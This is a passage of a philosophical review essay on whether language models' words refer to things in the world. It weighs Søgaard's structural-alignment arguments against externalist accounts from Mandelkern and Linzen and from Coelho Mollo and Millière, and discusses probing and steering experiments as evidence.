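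To decide between the two, we need to know what the model is succeeding at. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that the news spreads slowly, and that nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. It has failed if its task is to state the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most probable next word, because most people are still writing "Warsaw".

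Williams determines a model's task by looking at how the model learned. Training on text compares the predicted word with the actual one and corrects the difference, so it doesn't correct a continuation for being false if it is likely. A model with only this training therefore has the task of producing probable text. Many chatbots are trained further using people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as honesty, and Williams thinks these chatbots can acquire the task of giving true answers.

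A model trained only on text could still represent the real capitals, rather than word statistics, as a step towards predicting what people will write. If the context suggests that the writer is bad at geography, for example, the model could start from the true answer and adjust it. Whether any model works like this is an empirical question.

### Experiments on the inside of models

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal states and observe how its output changes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose work Williams discusses, studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They found that at certain layers the model adds a particular vector to its current state, and that without it the model would answer "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When they added the vector from the Polish case where the model was about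 to name another country, the model named that country's capital instead, answering "Beijing" rather than "China" and "Mogadishu" rather than "Somalia".

The trick often moved the right city up the model's ranking without changing its answer, and it had no effect in 37% of the capital-city cases. It is still decent evidence of causal sensitivity, at least for this one relation. Williams tentatively suggests that the model may calculate the step from "France" to "Paris" and take the same step from "Poland". Sensitivity to these steps wouldn't show that a model is sensitive to distances in general, which Søgaard's alignment experiments measure.

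Mallory partly fills this gap with an argument from the design of the Transformer. Its attention heads compare pairs of vectors by multiplying them together, so the relations between vectors directly affect what the model does next. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into a single vector and have no operation that makes this comparison. The argument makes causal sensitivity more plausible in general, but it has no bearing on success relevance, because attention heads would compare vectors in the same way even if the vectors reflected only the statistics of text.

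Chen and colleagues (2023), also discussed by Williams, came closer to testing success relevance. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to read a place's latitude and longitude from the internal states of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When a prompt mentioned a city such as Tokyo, they pushed the model's state towards or away from the state that the probe associated with the city's true position, then asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing the state away made the answers much worse, and pushing it closer made them slightly better.

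The models seem to have been using their internal map, but Williams has two reservations. First, Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth. Williams thinks the right measure was how probable the answers were as text, because neither model had been trained on human feedback. Second, they altered only the map's match with real geography and didn't compare this with its match to word statistics. Moving Tokyo away from its true coordinates may well also move it away from "Japan" and "Osaka", in which case the answers should get worse whichever match the models rely on.

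In the experiment Williams proposes, researchers would adjust the geometry of one layer to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to fit the statistics of which names occur together more closely. They would see which change improves performance more. Performance would mean producing probable text for a model trained only on text, and giving true answers for one also trained on human feedback. The test needs cases where the facts and the statistics differ, such as Australia, which probably occurs more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria, which probably occurs more often with Lagos than with Abuja.

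A model that only has to produce probable text could still do better by fitting the facts. "Sydney" is the better guess in most sentences about Australia, but "Canberra" is better after "the capital of Australia is", so a layer that encoded the real capitals might improve predictions overall. A defender of the rival explanation could respond by including that phrase among the statistics that the model tracks. The more detailed the statistics become, the more closely they agree with the facts, until they differ only in cases like Kraków. So the experiment can refute the claim that a model relies on simple statistics about which names go together, but probably not the claim that it relies on statistics of some kind.

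In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to research on models trained to predict moves in board games. These models encode the position on the board in ways that causally affect their output. The case for exploitation is stronger here, because which moves are legal depends on the position. Board games are also a very favourable case, since a record of the moves completely determines the position, whereas even a lot of text about Poland doesn't determine where its government is located.

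### Søgaard's appeal to Shea

Søgaard took up the question of use in a 2025 paper. He thanks Williams for feedback but doesn't cite Williams's article, so the paper isn't a direct answer, but both draw on Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). For Shea, a system can exploit a structural correspondence if it is systematically sensitive to the relations among its internal states and if the corresponding relations in the world matter to the system. To give those states content, the correspondence must also play an "unmediated" part in explaining how well the system performs, meaning a part that doesn't depend on some other correspondence.

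Søgaard argues that language models meet the whole standard. He says, drawing also on Merullo and colleagues, that they use distances and steps between vectors to draw inferences and complete analogies, and that the models' success depends on making correct inferences about the world. For the explanatory part of the standard, he cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure resembled that of models of other languages or that of knowledge bases (organised stores of facts).

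The evidence for sensitivity is reasonable, but the rest of the evidence doesn't exclude the word-statistics rival. In the Kraków case, a model trained only on text succeeds by saying "Warsaw" even though its inference about the world is wrong. Resemblance and performance rise together, as we would expect if Søgaard were right, but we would also expect this if more text and better training improved each separately. When the resemblance is to a model of another language, the comparison doesn't involve anything outside text. The rival explanation is that the match with the world is mediated by the match with the text. Ruling it out would require changing one match while holding the other steady, as in Williams's experiment.

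Søgaard reports a more basic doubt about Shea's theory from the philosopher Frances Egan (2020). Many correlations might help explain a system's success, and Egan thinks Shea chooses among them by simplicity. That is a practical matter of what makes a good explanation for us, and Egan doesn't see how it could determine what a state is about in a theory that is supposed to appeal only to natural facts. The choice between word statistics and the world seems to raise this problem. If both explain the answer "Warsaw", and we choose one because it is simpler, then what the model represents seems to depend on which explanations we prefer.

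Egan prefers to rely on proper functions, roughly what things are for. Søgaard accommodates this by letting either an unmediated explanation or a proper function satisfy his test. He says the structure of the vector space results from training to predict words and directly serves that purpose. The structure is then no accident, but it could serve word prediction by tracking words rather than the things they refer to. Søgaard notices that "function" is ambiguous here, because developers also select models for what they can do. If they select for true answers, "Warsaw" counts as a failure after all, though the reason is the model's history, not its structure.

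### Alignable and aligned

Even a model that exploits its structure needs something to match that structure with. The Color Radio has a camera, but a text-only model, like the octopus, has only messages. A good mapping between its word space and a space of pictures may exist, but the two are not aligned until somebody supplies the pictures and computes the mapping.

Søgaard treats alignability as sufficient for reference. Under his 2025 test, a model has referential semantics if its world model is "sufficiently rich to align the two", given the right kind of explanation or function. He calls this kind of reference "latent". Alignability offers a real answer to Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus could not pick out a coconut if it saw one. Given eyes and a good enough word space, the octopus might work out which things were coconuts, although blind matching of words and pictures has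 so far worked for only about 40 categories. But being able to acquire reference is different from having it. The text on a hard drive is alignable too, since word vectors get their structure from such text, yet hardly anyone would say that the drive refers to coconuts. Søgaard could reply that a model uses this structure and a hard drive doesn't. The question would then again be whether the model uses its match with the world or only its match with the text.

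The same difficulty affects his main argument that models have more than inferential semantics. Models have made it possible to build bilingual dictionaries without supervision, and he says they could not have done so if they had learned only inferential semantics. However, two languages whose words stand in the same relations to one another could be matched by those relations alone. The resulting dictionary would pair "lemon" with the Finnish "sitruuna" without showing what either word refers to. Søgaard adds that one could make the argument with pictures instead. This version is better because a picture is not an expression, but the model still contributes only a set of relations among words to the match.

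Søgaard limits his claim by distinguishing two kinds of referential semantics. The weak kind links words to some representation of the world, such as image vectors or brain activity, while the strong kind links them to the world itself. He says the evidence supports at least the weak kind.

This concedes a lot, because every alignment experiment maps vectors onto other vectors and so could show at most weak reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière take reference in the relevant sense to be the connection with the world itself, and they observe that "grounding vectors in other vectors" leaves open how any of the vectors come to be about anything. On that definition, Søgaard's experimental results don't contradict them. Both sides can agree that vectors for words line up with vectors for pictures, and that this doesn't yet explain what makes any of those vectors about lemons.

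Søgaard replies that people generally have no direct access to the world either, only to representations of it. If so, it would be unfair to demand more of a model. But a person's visual impression of a lemon ordinarily comes from a lemon, and so does a photograph of one. A text-only model has only the words of people who have seen lemons, so if its own words refer to lemons in the strong sense, they must do so through those people.

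## The objection that reference depends on outside causes

Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends on causes and history outside the speaker. For example, nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, but we can talk about him because other people did so before us. In the best-known version of this view, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, somebody names a thing, others pick up the name, and later uses refer to that thing, whatever picture the speaker has in mind. As Søgaard remarks, a man called James probably got his name because somebody baptised him and the people around him picked it up, not because he fit the description of a James.

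On this view, a text-only model's words might well refer to lemons, but not because of the shape of its vector space. Eichholtz goes further and argues that most theories of representation require the right historical relations between a representation and the thing it represents, and that the vectors cannot have these relations. If that is right, a closer match between words and pictures wouldn't supply them.

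### Luke, the ants and Twin Earth

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, are friendlier to language models. They don't discuss Søgaard, but their examples bear on his argument. A student, Luke, has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone, because they don't belong, as Luke does, to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

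Mandelkern and Linzen also use Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets may associate exactly the same things with the word "water". But the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that is the liquid each community has been using the word for.

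Both stories are problems for the idea that words refer by matching structures. If we searched for whatever best fits Luke's beliefs about "Peano", we would find Gödel. The two liquids stand in the same relations to rain, thirst and rivers, so we couldn't use those relations to tell which one a word refers to. A language model is trained on far more text about Peano than Luke read, and it will usually match the name to the right person. But if every text in its training data repeated Luke's mistake, the best match would be Gödel, though an externalist would say the name still referred to Peano.

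Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against the argument that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that strings don't determine what they refer to. They answer that the strings in the training data have histories, which can fix reference even if the model has no access to them. This leaves the question of whether a model belongs to our linguistic community. They don't claim decisively that it does, but they compare it with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a screen. They think most people would accept that Izzy's word "Peano" refers to Peano.

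Perhaps a speaker must also intend to use the name as others use it. Mandelkern and Linzen find this plausible if the intention can be implicit, as it presumably is in young children, and they leave open whether models can have it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for the requirement, noting that Kripke thought speakers can borrow a name's reference only if they intend to defer to others. This brings back Bender and Koller's concern with speakers' intentions.

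### What training selects for

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, warns that the causal history a model's words inherit from human speakers may not be enough for reference. The model may also need functions that involve the world, which it would have to acquire through learning or selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière build their theory on this idea and set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of people and texts, and it must have survived evolution, learning or training because carrying that information was useful.

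Language models meet the information condition fairly easily, since people who live in the world wrote the text. They have more trouble with the selection condition, because training on text rewards a state for helping to predict words. Fine-tuning on human feedback also rewards factual accuracy, so a state that helps to produce true answers can persist because of the information it carries about the world. But raters can only reward answers they believe, so in the Kraków example a rater who hadn't heard the news would keep approving "Warsaw". Fine-tuning therefore links the model to the world through people's judgements about Poland instead of their habits of writing about it.

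On this theory, a camera alone doesn't give a model's words reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels, and that connecting a language model to a robot doesn't give it any new ability to refer. The Color Radio would probably fail their test, because it only fits words to the camera's signals, and nothing it does with the result can go well or badly.

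In 2026 they took more interest in models that learn to see and act together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models train on images, language, readings of the robot's body and records of its movements. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world. This satisfies the selection condition more directly than a rater's approval does.

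Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training could favour features of the world that match no human concept. Søgaard's experiments are some evidence that the contents aren't wholly alien. If a model divided up the world in an entirely inhuman way, its vectors shouldn't line up so well with brain scans and pictures.

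### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard responded to the externalists in his 2025 paper, where he sorts positions in the debate by whether they accept each of four claims: (1) language models have inferential semantics; (2) they have referential semantics because of an internal world model; (3) they have referential semantics because of external causes, such as training data, developers and the way people select models; and (4) only chatbots have referential semantics, because they learn from people's responses. That allows 16 combinations, or 12 if no one can hold both the third and fourth claims. Søgaard found five of these combinations in the literature.

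The best-known paper on the view that models have only inferential semantics is *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill. They hold that meaning lies largely in the relations among concepts, which is plausible for a concept like "prime number", and that a model can learn those relations from text. William Rapaport had said much the same about language technology 20 years earlier. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy also reached this position in a rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen. They accept the externalist account of reference for certain parts of speech but not in general. They also point out that models process tokens, which are often fragments of words, and that a fragment may have no history of referring to anything.

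Holger Lyre and Ellie Pavlick share Søgaard's earlier view. Søgaard counts Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, Steffen Koch, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, 2024) among the externalists. Patrick Butlin argues that chatbots can share our concepts because they rely on what people tell them.

| | Inferential semantics | Reference from internal structure | Reference from outside causes | Reference for chatbots only | Holders, according to Søgaard |
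|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | Searle; Bender and Koller; Landgrebe and Smith |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | Rapaport; Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | Søgaard in 2022 and 2023; Pavlick; Lyre |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald; Koch |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
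| 6 | yes | yes | yes | no | Søgaard in 2025 |

The sixth position departs from Søgaard's earlier argument. In 2022 and 2023 he relied on structure alone, and used the outside world only to explain how the structure got into the text. He now says that some concepts, such as colours, naturally get their reference through a world model, while others, such as proper names, get it more naturally through chains of use.

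Søgaard gives a weak reason for adding outside causes. He says it is an open empirical question whether a model can learn the special status of deictic expressions, such as "here" and "I", from statistics about which words occur together alone. The reference of these expressions depends on who is speaking and where. Because "the jury is still out", he prefers the position that leaves room for outside causes. But an open question is a reason to suspend judgement, and Søgaard goes further in his abstract, where he says that both kinds of cause ground reference. He is more cautious in his conclusion, where he describes the sixth position as "more agnostic" and finds "some, though not strong, reasons" to prefer pure externalism to the purely structural view.

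Deictic words are also an odd choice for Søgaard, who defines semantic understanding to exclude context outside the text. A model could learn from text that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but however good its world model, it couldn't tell whom the word refers to on a given occasion without knowing who is speaking. Luke's mistake about Peano would have made a stronger case for outside causes, because Luke's internal picture points to the wrong person.

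### Whether the labels fit

Søgaard files Coelho Mollo and Millière under "chatbots only", but that label was already too strong for the 2023 preprint he cites. There they made their case for certain models, "particularly those fine-tuned" on human feedback, and also mentioned models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The final version appeared in February 2026, after Søgaard's paper, and they no longer belong in the fifth row. In their post about it, they say, more tentatively than they do about fine-tuning, that training on text prediction alone "may sometimes be enough", most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games.

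They don't quite fit the fourth row either. Their theory requires the right internal states, which must carry information and help produce the output, as well as the right history. That puts them closer to the sixth position than their place in the table suggests, although they deny that structural similarity is enough for reference.

Other entries are doubtful too. Mandelkern and Linzen do not go as far as saying that models' words refer. They name Pavlick's account and Coelho Mollo and Millière's as the closest to their own, but Søgaard puts the three accounts in different rows. Lyre distinguishes functional, social and causal grounding and finds some of each in language models, which is close to Søgaard's sixth position. Søgaard admits in a footnote that Lederman and Mahowald are "arguably agnostic" about whether models understand anything. His table is therefore more reliable as a list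 of possible views than as a record of who holds them. The table does distinguish arguments that others treat as the same. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) credits Søgaard, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Mandelkern and Linzen with the point that models' outputs are isomorphic with parts of the world, but that is not Mandelkern and Linzen's argument.

### Identical copies

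Søgaard's main argument against the "chatbots only" view is a thought experiment. Suppose that a language model, A, is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning it into a chatbot, B, changes none of its parameters. On this view, B understands language and A doesn't. Suppose also that both are put online and people copy them repeatedly. The view then implies that some of the copies understand language and others don't, although they are all identical, which Søgaard finds absurd.

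Externalists can answer with the familiar Twin Earth case, which Søgaard doesn't mention, where two speakers are alike inside but refer to different things. He could point out that both speakers refer to something, whereas A is supposed to refer to nothing. But the ants' sentence also looks the same as Luke's, and only Luke's is about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition commits them to a similar verdict about whole models. If a model's numbers matched those of a trained model by luck, its states would refer to nothing, because nothing had selected them.

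Much of the absurdity comes from the word "understands". We expect understanding, but not reference, to show in what a system can do, and A and B can do exactly the same things. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some models' states refer, and deny that this amounts to understanding, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to their claim. It works better against Butlin if, as Søgaard says, Butlin's claim is about understanding.

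The argument also threatens Søgaard's sixth position. Developers on Earth and Twin Earth could train models on exactly the same texts and end up with identical parameters. If outside causes help to fix reference, "water" would refer to H<sub>2</sub>O in the Earth model and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model. Søgaard could accept this and add that both still have a world model, so neither lacks understanding altogether. That seems reasonable, but he would be conceding that identical models can differ in what their words refer to.

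Søgaard anticipates the reply that feedback counts only if it has enough influence on the model. In that case, he says, a difference in the hundredth decimal place of one number could separate a model that understands from one that doesn't. But his own theory has a similar problem, since he admits there is no principled cut-off for how many everyday concepts a world model must cover.

Søgaard has a simpler argument against Butlin, which doesn't rely on identical copies. Butlin requires, among other things, that a chatbot defer to experts, so that it stops applying a concept to something when they say the concept doesn't fit. Søgaard replies that if authors count as experts, training on text already makes a chatbot defer to them.

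### Bad training and random starts

Søgaard objects that externalists in general set too permissive a standard. Training often goes wrong, but a model that had learned only the rule about capital letters and full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model. Similarly, two models might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". If the training data contain no other slammed doors, Søgaard says, an externalist has no reason to think that the first model understands the sentence better.

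This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a causal connection is enough for understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't say that. They ask whether a model's words refer, leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and conclude that reference is "surprisingly easy". Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke understands next to nothing about Peano. Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that meaningful text can come even from n-gram models, which are simple programs that choose each word by counting which words have followed the last few.

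The objection suggests a better defence of the sixth position than Søgaard's own. Outside causes could determine what a word refers to, while internal structure determines how well a speaker or a model understands it. Luke and a historian of mathematics would then refer to the same man with very different degrees of understanding, as would a bad model and a good one.

Søgaard's last argument, the Initialization Argument, is about the random numbers that developers give a neural network before training begins. Outside causes don't completely determine those numbers, he says, and the numbers influence how the network turns out, so outside causes don't completely determine the trained network. He compares training to climbing to the nearest peak in the Himalayas, where the peak you reach depends on where you start. He concludes that a purely externalist account of language models must be incomplete.

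The premise about outside causes is doubtful because the numbers are only pseudo-random. A program calculates them from a seed value that a person sets. Søgaard concedes in a footnote that his argument fails if externalists count the seed and the program among the outside causes, though he doubts these would explain anything.

He also considers the reply that different starting points make no relevant difference, since models that start from different numbers often end up with similar structures. He counters with a 2021 study he wrote with Karthikeyan K on influence estimates, which measure how much each training example contributed to a model's predictions. When two models were trained identically except for their random starting numbers, the average correlation between their estimates was only 2–4%, where 100% would be perfect agreement.

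So which examples get credit depends heavily on the random start, at least as these methods estimate it. The two models' words could still refer to the same things, just as two students can learn about Peano from different books and still talk about the same man. Externalists claim that outside causes fix what words refer to, and they needn't claim that those causes fix every number in a network or every connection in a brain. To refute them, Søgaard would have to show that the random part of the network affects reference, and the correlation doesn't show that.

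### Søgaard in the wider debate

Søgaard's belief that text-only models can understand language was fairly common when he first defended it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík has also argued that language models have semantics as well as syntax, and that their understanding is not just a simulation.

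In a 2024 talk in Danish, *Hvorfra ved vi, hvad en sprogmodel ved?* ("How do we know what a language model knows?"), Søgaard moved from reference to knowledge. On a common philosophical view, knowing something requires something like a theory of the world and a justification for what one says. According to the abstract, models that are large and good enough build something rather like theories of the world, and we can often extract justifications for their statements that are at least as valid as people's. Søgaard extends his claims about structure in the talk but doesn't answer the externalists, and he doesn't seem to have published a reply to them since the 2025 paper.

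The externalist side is also unsettled. In May 2026, Florin Cojocariu replied to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that they have not solved the problem. A month later, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objected that an account of how a model's states "hook onto" things leaves the model's internal organisation unexplained. Søgaard keeps world models in his theory for much the same reason. A good model and a bad one can share a causal history, so that history can't explain why only the good one represents a car as a vehicle.
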